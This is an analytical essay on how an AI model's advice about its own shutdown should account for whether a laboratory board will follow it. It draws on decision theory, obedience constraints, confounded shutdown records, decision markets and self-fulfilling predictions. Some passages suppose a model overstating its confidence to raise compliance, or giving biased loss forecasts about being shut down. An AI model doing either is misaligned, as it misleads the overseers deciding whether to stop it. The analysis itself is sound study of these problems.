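At c = 0.5, a model that minimizes expected loss recommends continuing, even though an orderly shutdown would still be better by 10.

The two-thirds standard is more demanding than it sounds because an orderly shutdown has four stages here: giving notice, moving users' work, stopping the model and storing the weights. If the board completes each stage with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then c is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, just below two-thirds.

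The threshold also depends on how bad half-measures would be. If an orderly shutdown causes a loss of a, continuing a loss of k and half-measures a loss of h, with a < k < h, the threshold is (h − k)/(h − a). With half-measures at 35 it falls to 1/3, and with half-measures at 110 it rises to 8/9. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a similar example, in which a policy that is better when followed fully beats current practice only if the decision-maker follows it more than 95% of the time. That policy leads to unfamiliar situations, such as the use of a newly introduced treatment, where the decision-maker's old habits do harm. A board that has never wound down a model could likewise do harm by falling back on old habits once it has begun.

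### What "continue" conceals

Suppose that at a second laboratory an orderly shutdown would cause a loss of 35, and the board would certainly complete it. Both laboratories' models output "continue". Even if the boards asked for the expected loss after shutdown advice, both would be told 35. But the second board should keep its model running, while the first should work on its ability to shut a model down, because a reliable shutdown would reduce its loss by 10.

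The advice also gives the first board little incentive to improve its preparations. If the board follows the advice, its expected loss is 30 or 50 − 30c, whichever is smaller. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.6 changes neither the recommendation nor the loss. Once c is above 2/3, each further increase of 0.1 lowers the expected loss by 3 units. A board that judged its preparations by whether the advice changed might abandon them before reaching that point.

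The model's estimate of c may also be wrong. Suppose the model estimates c at 0.5 when it is really 0.9. Shutdown advice would actually have an expected loss of 23, but the model recommends continuing and the laboratory bears a loss of 30. The mistake stays hidden because nobody sees how the board would have responded to shutdown advice. The opposite mistake is easier to discover. If the model estimated c at 0.9 when it was really 0.5, it would recommend a shutdown, and half the time the board would visibly fail to complete it.

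Very little evidence would correct the pessimistic model. If it starts by treating every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its expected compliance is 1/2. After n shutdown recommendations, of which the board has carried out k, its expected compliance is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. One completed shutdown would raise the figure to 2/3, where the two recommendations have equal expected loss, and a second would raise it to 3/4. But a model that always chooses the smaller expected loss never makes the first recommendation, so it never gets this evidence. If it advised many similar laboratories, it might accept an extra expected loss of 5 on a few early occasions in order to learn. With one laboratory and one shutdown, it would have no later decisions in which to use what it learned.

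In de Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, the decision-maker may never learn how reliable a machine is, but she gets some evidence whenever she acts. The pessimistic model's advice produces none, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. For instance, the board could rehearse by retiring a minor model or moving one group of users.

### Discounting twice

A board that knows its own weaknesses may correct for them even though the model has already done so, and so count them twice. Suppose c is 0.75. The expected loss after shutdown advice is 27.5, so the model recommends shutting down and reports that figure. If the board takes 27.5 to be the loss from a shutdown that goes to plan, it will allow for failure again and get 0.75 × 27.5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 33. It will then keep the model running at a loss of 30, although following the advice would have had an expected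 loss of 27.5.

In general, the doubly discounted loss is

c(50 − 30c) + 50(1 − c) = 50 − 30c²,

which is below 30 only if c exceeds the square root of 2/3, about 0.82. Any board with compliance between 0.67 and 0.82 would therefore reject advice that had already taken its unreliability into account.

The opposite mistake occurs when the model and the board each leave the correction to the other. At c = 0.5, the model might report the loss of 20 for an orderly shutdown, and the board might assume that this figure already allows for failures. The board would then begin a shutdown with an expected loss of 35. The model could prevent both mistakes by saying whether its figure is for a completed shutdown or for whatever the board is likely to do.

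### When the board always follows the advice

If c is 1, the recommendation settles the decision. Each recommendation then has the same value as the action it names, and doubts about the board don't affect the ranking. But it is less clear what it means for the model to forecast its own shutdown. The model will be right whether it predicts and recommends shutdown or predicts and recommends survival. Both forecasts are fixed points, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. The model has to choose between them by comparing the losses, and its forecast follows from that choice.

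The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that "deliberation crowds out prediction": people who are deciding what to do cannot coherently assign probabilities to their own options. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined two arguments for this thesis in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). One of them assumes that a person's probabilities show up in the odds at which the person would bet. Suppose the board's chair has the deciding vote and considers a shutdown better by 10 units. She is offered a bet that the laboratory will continue, at odds of 5 to 1, with a stake of 1 and a possible gain of 5. She refuses, because to win 5 she would have to give up 10. She is then offered the same bet at even odds, with a stake of 20 and a possible gain of 20. She accepts and votes to continue. She has refused the better odds and taken the worse ones because of the size of the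 gain, so we cannot infer from her bets how likely she thought a shutdown was.

The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. The chair chooses by comparing the options, and the chance that she will pick an option doesn't affect how good it is.

Rabinowicz held that the thesis's supporters had not made a compelling case for it, and that even if it were true, it would matter less to decision theory and game theory than they claimed. Levi rejected both criticisms in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebutted many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggested several uses for probabilities of one's own choices. Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek was right about some of these arguments but had overlooked the best one and the most plausible version of the thesis.

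The betting argument seems weak, because it may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this kind of belief. The chair could be almost sure how she will vote even if no bet would reveal it. The compliance calculation does not depend on who is right, because it uses the probability of each decision given each recommendation, and never the probability that the model will make a particular recommendation. An unconditional forecast does depend on that second probability. If the board always follows the model's advice, a forecast by the model of an 80% chance of its own shutdown implies an 80% chance that it will recommend shutdown, so the board should ask what it recommends.

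The thesis also allows the board to forecast its own future behaviour. A board deciding today whether to begin a shutdown isn't yet deciding whether to abandon it in the fourth month, so it can predict whether it will. Philosophers disagree about whether that prediction should affect today's decision.

### Whether advice should allow for weakness

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in a 1986 paper. Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, had published the original version in 1978. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask somebody else, get mediocre comments and get a second-rate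 job. If she agrees but doesn't comment, the student will get no job. She is able to agree and comment, but if she agreed, she would put it off until too late.

Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. The laboratory's three outcomes rank in the same order, with completing the shutdown best, continuing second and half-measures worst. A model that recommends continuing because c is too low is reasoning like an actualist.

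Actualism is attractive because acting on it leads to better results. If the professor were told to agree, the student would miss out on a job, and telling a board with c = 0.5 to shut down would add 5 to its expected loss. Businesses already adjust advice in this way with some success. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite Sun and colleagues' study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers often overrode an algorithm's choice of box. The researchers changed the recommendations for orders on which an override was more likely than not, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

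The objection to actualism is that it lets people's faults excuse them. The professor escapes a duty because she would neglect it, and a careless board may keep running a harmful model that a careful board would have to shut down. Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman avoid this consequence, but must accept that the professor ought to do something that will, as things stand, end badly for the student.

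Jackson and Pargetter answered that it depends on the question. As quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they recommend "evaluating options in terms of what agents would do were they to adopt them", but treat the choice of which options to compare as a separate matter. They conclude that the professor ought to agree and write the comments, and also that she ought not to agree. This breaks a standard principle of the logic of obligation, by which anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. Their view fits the laboratory's case quite well, though it may sound paradoxical. The answer to "Should we begin a shutdown and complete it?" is yes, while the answer to "Should we begin one?" is no if c is 0.5. A board that asks "Should we shut down?" could mean either question.

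Another position, called securitism, counts as an agent's options only what she can secure by deciding now. If the board could sign a contract today with an outside firm that would move the users and stop the servers, then a completed shutdown is among its present options, and the model should recommend it. If no resolution passed today would prevent a loss of nerve in the fourth month, a completed shutdown is not among those options. The reason for a low c therefore matters. The encyclopedia notes that someone might fail to follow through because of ignorance or lack of skill as well as weakness of character, and a board needs a different remedy for each. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet deliberately leave the reason out of their theory, and prove that the best recommendation is the same under several different explanations of why people deviate. That is convenient for a designer who can't change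 how users behave, but a board can address the causes of its own failure to follow through.

An adviser's position differs from the professor's. The board partly controls its own future conduct, but the model has to predict it. So one can believe both that the board ought to complete a shutdown and that an adviser who can influence only whether it starts should warn against starting. The dilemma is hardest if the model may answer with only one word. If it can say that an orderly shutdown would mean a loss of 20, that an abandoned one would mean a loss of 50, and that it expects the board to finish about half the time, it has taken compliance into account without hiding the better action.

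### Advice that the board wants to follow

So far c has been a fixed number, but a board's willingness to follow advice depends partly on what it can infer from the advice. In work from the 1980s, the economist Roger Myerson studied mediators who give private recommendations to the players of a game. He showed that any result the players could reach in equilibrium with a mediator's help is also possible with recommendations that they are willing to follow. Economists call this requirement the obedience constraint. For a board that suffers a loss L(d, U) from decision d when the unknown facts are U, it is

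E[L(r, U) | R = r] ≤ E[L(d, U) | R = r]

for every recommendation r that the adviser sometimes gives and every alternative d. In words, once the board has heard the advice and drawn whatever conclusions it can from it, no other action looks better to it.

In the earlier laboratory example, serious and minor faults are equally common. The loss from a shutdown is 35 if the fault is serious and 5 if it is minor, while the loss from continuing is 50 or 10. Here we ignore half-measures and assume that the model can tell which kind of fault there is. We also assume that the board's members lose bonuses worth 12 if they shut the model down. Their own losses from a shutdown are then 47 and 17, so they want one only if the fault is probably serious.

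If the model recommends a shutdown in every case, its advice gives the board no information. The board expects an average loss of 32 from shutting down and 30 from continuing, so it ignores the advice. If the model recommends a shutdown only for serious faults, the board obeys, and the laboratory's expected loss, leaving out the bonuses, is 22.5. The model can reduce this loss to about 21.4 by also recommending a shutdown in three out of seven minor cases. Serious faults then account for 70% of its shutdown recommendations, and the board is just willing to obey because it expects a loss of 38 from either action. If the model recommended shutdowns any more often, the board would ignore them.

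Shutting down is better for the laboratory in all of these cases, yet the model has to say "continue" in some of them to keep its other advice credible. The result also requires the board to know the model's rule and trust the model to follow it. If the example again includes half-measures and c = 0.5, a board that knows it may not finish a shutdown will not want to begin one either, because it compares 35 with 30. "Shut down" then fails the obedience constraint until the board improves its chances of finishing.

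People may also follow advice they would otherwise reject, because they fear blame for ignoring it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an additional loss when a mistake goes against a recommendation. Its examples are a judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice and a doctor who skips a recommended test.

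In the laboratory's case, suppose the board loses 1 if it shuts down a safe model and 4 if it keeps a dangerous one. Without advice, it should continue as long as the chance of danger is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the model has recommended a shutdown, and the board would lose another 5 in blame if it kept the model and the model proved dangerous. The board then continues only if the chance is at most 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If it puts the chance at 15% after considering both its engineers' evidence and the advice, the added blame leads it to comply and shut the model down, even though continuing would be the better decision.

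McLaughlin and Spiess recommend that the algorithm give the recommendation that people have more to lose by rejecting less often, or return "don't know" when it is least certain, which leaves people free to use their own knowledge. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar option in a model of repeated decisions, and its algorithms learn to give advice only at critical moments. But withholding advice about shutdown is not neutral, because the model keeps running in the meantime.

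Fear of blame may also improve compliance only in appearance. A board that doesn't want a shutdown but is afraid to reject the advice openly could announce one and then carry it out only partly. Publication could add to this pressure by making it more embarrassing to deviate from the advice.

### Separating the effect of advice from the effect of action

Researchers could in principle measure the effect of shutdown advice by assigning it at random across many laboratories. The intention-to-treat effect is the average loss among laboratories told to shut down minus the average loss among those told to continue, whether or not they followed the advice. The term comes from medical trials, which compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if they didn't take it. At c = 0.5 the effect is 35 − 30 = 5, so the advice does harm, although the effect of an orderly shutdown itself is 20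 − 30 = −10.

Researchers often use random advice as an instrumental variable to recover the effect of the action from the effect of the advice. They divide the intention-to-treat effect by the change in the share of people who take the action. This gives the average effect of the action among people whose decision the advice changes, provided that nobody reacts to the advice by doing the opposite and that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision. The second condition, called the exclusion restriction, is the assumption behind the chain R → D → Y.

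The method would work if failed shutdowns left the model running at a loss of 30. Shutdown advice would then have an expected loss of 25 and an intention-to-treat effect of −5, and dividing by 0.5 would give the correct −10. With half-measures, the intention-to-treat effect is +5, so an analyst who records only whether the board completed a shutdown gets +10, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. The exclusion restriction fails because the advice also causes half-measures, which the analyst has recorded as not shutting down.

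The same issue arises in a trial of advice to judges. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe to be the first randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal courts. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at hearings where a judge decides whether to release people after arrest. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors about a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then combines the scores with other considerations to recommend either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even.

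Imai and colleagues assume that the scores affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, because the person would hardly care whether the judge had seen the scores. They acknowledge that the scores might also influence conditions such as monitoring, which their measure of the decision leaves out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that the assumption would also fail if the judge told the person what the algorithm had recommended.

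The first year's data covered 1,891 cases. The judge granted 705 signature bonds with the scores and 705 without them, in groups of almost equal size, so the advice seems at first to have had no effect at all. Ben-Michael and colleagues' breakdown of the decisions shows that it did have some:

| | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds granted | 705 | 705 |
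| Agreement when the algorithm recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreement when it recommended a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Disagreement overall | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes cancelled out overall. The table also shows why a high rate of agreement can be misleading. The judge imposed cash bail in 52% of the cases where the algorithm recommended it, but would probably have done so in about 43% of them without seeing the recommendation. Showing the recommendation made a difference in only about eight cases in a hundred.

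Agreement was much higher for signature bonds, which the judge granted in three-quarters of all cases anyway. The laboratory example similarly assumes that the board always follows "continue" but only sometimes follows "shut down". But the 52% isn't a valid estimate of c, because a judge can impose bail in a single order, while a board has to carry out a shutdown over months. The judge's overrides weren't obviously mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that always following the algorithm would generally have made them worse.

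### How far people follow AI advice

The Dane County result is fairly typical of courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that risk assessment in criminal justice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override the advice. Overrides are also common in business. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants rejected a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and these rejections reduced profitability by almost 6%.

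In recent experiments, advice from language models influenced people more in some settings than in others. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise the original choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) made changes, nearly all of them towards the advice, but on average they moved only about halfway. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

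Following advice halfway is reasonable with a pension, because a portfolio halfway between two others has roughly intermediate risk, but it is the worst response to a shutdown recommendation. If boards respond to advice as these savers did, most would start a recommended shutdown but few would complete it, so counting how many responded would greatly overstate c. We can't tell from the experiment whether boards would respond this way, because a pension holder can stop at any point, while a board may feel bound to finish what it has announced.

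Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no significant effect on behaviour. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 for those who received no advice. Yet participants rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so a laboratory shouldn't infer compliance from how much its board says it trusts the model.

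The same experiment provides a rare measurement of the gap between a model's own choice and its advice. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues attribute this gap to the model accommodating the user's point of view. They did not test whether it was predicting what people would agree to, so the result isn't evidence that the model took expected compliance into account. It does show that a model's advice can differ greatly from its own choice without anybody having designed it to.

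Compliance also depends on how confident the advice sounds. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to follow an AI's wrong answer if the AI was overconfident, and less likely if its stated confidence was accurate. This gives a model that takes compliance into account a reason to exaggerate its confidence. If hiding its doubts about an orderly shutdown raised c from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss after shutdown advice would fall from 35 to 26. The board would be more likely to take the better action, but it would no longer know how sure the model was.

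## What past shutdown decisions can and cannot show

Records of earlier shutdowns are the obvious source for a model's loss estimates of 20 and 30. But the way boards chose which models to shut down confounds the averages in these records. Suppose a group of laboratories has pooled its records of 100 faulty models, 80 with mild faults and 20 with severe ones.

| | Models shut down | Average loss | Models kept running | Average loss |
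|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fault | 10 | 10 | 70 | 15 |
| Severe fault | 16 | 60 | 4 | 90 |
| All | 26 | 40.8 | 74 | 19.1 |

Shutting down reduced the loss from both kinds of fault, yet in the bottom row the average loss is more than twice as high after shutdown as after continuing. The averages are (10 × 10 + 16 × 60)/26 = 40.8 after shutdown and (70 × 15 + 4 × 90)/74 = 19.1 after continuing.

An analyst can correct for severity as before, by weighting the averages for mild and severe faults by their shares of all 100 cases, which gives

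- shutting down: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20
- continuing: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 90 = 30.

Boards mostly shut models down for severe faults, so these faults have a weight of 16/26, or 62%, in the raw average after shutdown. If the 26 models shut down had stayed in operation, their average loss would have been 61.2, which is 42.1 more than the average loss from the models that boards kept. Shutdown reduced the loss by 20.4 on average, and subtracting this from 42.1 leaves the raw gap of 21.7.

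Boards with other habits would have left a different record of the same faults:

| How boards chose | Shut down (mild, severe) | Average after shutdown | Average after continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for severe faults | 10, 16 | 40.8 | 19.1 |
| By tossing a coin | 40, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sparing their flagship models, which had most of the severe faults | 40, 2 | 12.4 | 38.3 |

A model that learned from the raw averages in the top row would advise continuing. One that learned from the bottom row would advise shutting down, but would put the benefit at 26 instead of 10. A language model trained on many accounts of shutdowns may pick up a similar bias, since people probably write more about shutdowns that followed serious trouble.

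### When nobody recorded severity

An analyst who doesn't know how severe each fault was has only the bottom row, and at least two explanations fit it. Boards may have shut down the worst cases, as they did here, or they may have decided at random, in which case the shutdown itself adds 21.7 to the loss.

The analyst can't tell which is true but can still calculate limits on the average loss from each action. If every loss is between 0 and 100, shutting down the 74 models that boards kept would have produced an average loss in that range. The average loss from shutting down every model is therefore between 0.26 × 40.8 = 10.6 and 10.6 + 74 = 84.6. The same reasoning puts the average loss from continuing every model between 14.1 and 40.1. If the analyst also assumes that boards shut down the worse cases, the average loss is at most 40.8 for shutting down and at least 19.1 for continuing. The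 ranges become 10.6 to 40.8 and 19.1 to 40.1, which still overlap, so the analyst can't rank the two actions from the record alone.

### Betting on a shutdown

Some economists would use a market instead. Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets" in 1999 and later called their use in government "futarchy". In his slides *Conditional Markets*, he suggests betting on war deaths if the United States moves troops, or on a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive. For the laboratory, one market would trade contracts that pay an amount equal to the eventual loss, and would refund all trades if the board keeps the model. A second market would trade the same contracts but refund all trades if the board shuts the model down. The board would compare the two prices.

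Suppose traders know everything in the 100-case record, including the boards' habits, but only the board knows how severe this fault is. Traders will value the shutdown contract at 40.8, because they would infer from a decision to shut down that the fault is probably severe, and the contract for keeping the model running at 19.1. Both prices are correct given what the traders know, and anyone who sold the shutdown contract for 20 would lose 20.8 on average. But a board that reads the prices as the effects of its two options will keep the model running.

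The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), raises this objection to decision markets in general, because their prices are conditional probabilities and a decision needs causal ones. In one example, traders think that Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but they have also heard a rumour that Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would look true, and she might go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on his dismissal could therefore be low even though dismissing him would raise it. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first general statement of the problem.

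In the comments on Dynomight's essay, Hanson answered that prices converge on whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. This advice seems wrong for a board that knows more than the traders. Traders who bet on the estimates of 40.8 and 19.1 would win, but a board that used those estimates would continue in severe cases and lose an extra 30 each time.

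The board might instead promise to follow the market, whatever its engineers report. Its decision would then reveal nothing about the fault, and prices of 20 and 30 would be correct, as long as traders learned nothing new between setting the prices and the decision. Dynomight uses two coins to show what happens if traders do learn something. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. If traders find out which way B lands before trading ends, buyers of B will either win $1 or get their money back. B is therefore worth nearly $1 beforehand, although A is more likely to land heads. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A.

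No bad decision followed, because by the close everyone knew which way B would land. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the market could end at any time. Each day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30, ends the market on a 1, reveals the truth about B on a 2, and otherwise does nothing. The end and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If B has the higher price, then before the revelation its price u should satisfy

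u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41u),

where 0.41u is the refund if B turns out to be the tails coin. This gives u ≈ 0.74, so if the market ends first, the organiser flips the worse coin. Here the mistake costs only one percentage point. But the same calculation puts B above A whenever B has more than a 43% chance of being the heads coin, so the mistake could cost up to 17 points.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices, but he replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and somebody decides on the basis of it. His blog post *Decision Selection Bias* also grants that conditional and causal estimates can differ, a problem he had discussed since 1999. His remedies all aim to break that sequence of events. He says that people with access to the decision-makers' information should be free to trade,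 and that decision-makers should announce the timing of a decision just before they make it. If the timing is uncertain, they can open a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options.

For the laboratory, the simplest remedy is to publish the engineers' report before trading ends. If the fault were severe, prices would then be about 60 for shutting down and 90 for not shutting down. If it were mild, they would be about 10 and 15. Shutting down would correctly have the lower price in both cases. The board might object that the report would help attackers or lawyers. Disclosure is also less effective at showing motives. Denholm could publish every document she had and still not convince traders that she bore Musk no grudge.

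Random decisions remove the bias even if the board doesn't disclose what it knows. If a coin toss decides a few cases, and the market refunds all bets in the others, traders have no reason to infer anything from the decision and the prices should be 20 and 30. Hanson has suggested a version with smaller losses, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. Applied to the 26 shutdowns in the record, this would add 26.5 to a total loss of 2,470, or about 1%. Comparing the rejected shutdowns with the others would show the saving of 20.4 in the kind of case where boards choose shutdown. But somebody would have to keep running a model that the board believed dangerous, and few boards could defend that decision afterwards. Shutting down at random a few models that boards wanted to keep would be safer, though it would mostly measure the effect for mild faults.

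Dynomight is right that prices should not be read as effects when the board has private information. Careful design can avoid this problem, as Hanson says, but for a shutdown it requires the board to give up some secrecy or some control. Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts can remove this requirement.

The objection applies equally to a model's own conditional forecasts. A model asked "What loss do you expect if we shut you down?" may reason that the board would shut it down only after finding something serious, and answer 40.8. The board can avoid this by asking what loss to expect if it shut the model down because of a coin toss.

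### Forecasts that stay accurate while patients die

Tracking a forecaster's accuracy over time doesn't solve the problem either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will live another six months, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. The hospital therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have a poor prognosis, even though these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

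To see what happens to the model's score, suppose that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

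The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, is here the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When the model gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of two shares: the survivors for whom it predicted the better outcome, and the deaths for which it predicted the worse one. These shares are 60/100 and 60/100 before the change, and 60/80 and 80/120 after it. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 even though 20 more patients die, because the additional deaths are all among patients for whom the model predicted the worse outcome.

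Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if it makes outcomes worse for some group. Kopec uses "self-fulfilling" differently. Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone in two groups of fixed size, and now treats only the group with the better predicted survival. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the chances of survival in group x with and without treatment. The model is self-fulfilling if p₁(x) ≥ p₀(x) in both groups, and harmful if p₁(x) > p₀(x) in the group that loses treatment. It is therefore both if treatment helps the group that loses it and does not hurt the other. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

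A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in this setting can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment that affected survival. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new data, the new model would predict 20% survival for these patients. It would be calibrated and have the higher AUC, and neither measure would show the harm. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes the same danger in decisions to withdraw treatment as futile, because the patients' deaths then appear to confirm the judgement.

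A useful warning can lose accuracy for the opposite reason. Suppose a forecaster rates 100 models as high-risk and 100 as low-risk, and that 40 of the high-risk models and 10 of the low-risk models would have serious failures if nobody acted. The AUC is 0.70. If laboratories respond by repairing or shutting down the high-risk models, and only 10 of those fail, the AUC drops to 0.50, no better than chance. A laboratory that judged the forecaster by this score would stop using it, even though acting on its warnings had prevented 30 failures.

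### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general form of this problem in 1976. Governments were using statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that the relationships in these models depended on what people expected under the old policy. A new policy would change people's expectations and behavior, and therefore the relationships the government was relying on. The usual example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which broke down in the 1970s after governments had tried to exploit it.

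The average of 40.8 after shutdown is a relationship of this kind. If a new adviser persuaded boards to shut down every faulty model, that average would fall to 20, even though the effect of a shutdown would be the same. The losses within each level of severity do not depend on how often boards shut models down, so this change would not affect the adjusted figures.

Adjusting past shutdown records for severity works only while the severity labels keep the same meaning, and people's responses to the model's advice might change that meaning. If engineers learn that a "severe" label leads to a shutdown, they may start to label severe faults as mild. Suppose keeping a model running caused an average loss of 15 in 80 mild cases and 90 in 20 severe cases. If engineers relabelled half of the severe cases as mild, the average loss for "mild" cases would rise from 15 to (80 × 15 + 10 × 90)/90, or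 about 23.3. An adviser that still used the old figure would underestimate the danger of keeping a "mild" model running.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the size of the error for forecasts that affect outcomes directly. In a simple case, each extra unit in the forecast adds α to the outcome. An analyst learns to predict outcomes while an institution uses one forecasting model, and the institution then replaces that model. The analyst's mean squared error grows by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If α is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 20, the squared error grows by 100. This is equivalent to being off by 10, which is as large as the difference between shutting down and continuing.

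### Learning from recorded forecasts

Analysts can sometimes learn a forecast's effect from past data that include the forecasts. In their method, "predicting from predictions", Mendler-Dünner and colleagues train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features of a case and the forecast that people received. They aim to estimate E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the expected outcome in a case with features x if the forecast were set to ŷ. If that works, an institution can estimate the consequences of a new forecasting model before using it.

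Most forecasting models always give the same forecast for the same facts, which makes it hard to separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the facts. Suppose that x is a fault's severity score, that the published forecast was always 2x, and that the loss was always 5x. The fault may have caused the whole loss. Or it may have caused 3x and the forecast the other 2x, with each unit of forecast adding one unit of loss. Both accounts fit every past case, but if the laboratory starts publishing 3x, the loss would be 5x under the first and 6x under the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no amount of such data can identify the forecast's effect.

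They give three conditions under which it can:

- **The forecasts were partly random.** Similar cases then received different forecasts, and an analyst can compare what followed. The old forecasts must have covered any figure that the new model might give in the same kind of case. Noise added to protect privacy can serve this purpose.
- **The forecasting model was more complex than the direct effect of the facts.** If the forecast was 2x + x² and the loss was 5x + x², and the fault's own effect is a multiple of x, then the fault must have caused 3x and the forecast the rest. The two effects must add together, and the forecast's effect must have a known form, such as a straight line.
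- **The forecasts came in a few separate values.** If a model recommended a shutdown whenever the score passed 70, cases scoring 69 and 71 were nearly alike but received opposite advice. A sudden change in the average loss at 70 then shows the effect of the advice. To apply that result to cases far from 70, the analyst must assume that the effects of the fault and the advice simply add together.

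In experiments with census data and simulated effects, adding the forecast as an input made predictions worse when none of these conditions held. When one did, the model that used the forecast as an input still predicted well after the forecasting model changed. Because shutdown advice has only two possible answers, comparing cases just above and just below a threshold seems the best way to study it. But that comparison measures the value of recommending shutdown, including cases where the recommendation isn't carried out, and can't show what an orderly shutdown would do for a model with a score of 95.

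### Correcting for a system already in use

Once boards start to follow a model's advice, that advice affects the data that developers might use to retrain the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) simulates an alarm for high-risk cases. Before anyone used the alarm, about half of all cases ended badly. Once people acted on every predicted risk above 50%, the rate fell to about 3%. In the new data, the high-risk cases looked safe because people had treated them. After being retrained on that data, the alarm no longer flagged such cases, and the rate of bad outcomes rose by about 47 percentage points.

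Boeken and colleagues prove that the facts and outcomes from one period are not enough to estimate what would happen without the alarm, or with a different one. An analyst also needs enough other variables that, once these and the facts of the case are known, the outcome no longer depends on whether the alarm was in use. Usually these are the action people took and anything that affected both the action and the outcome. The analyst must observe these variables under both arrangements, but needs the outcomes under only one.

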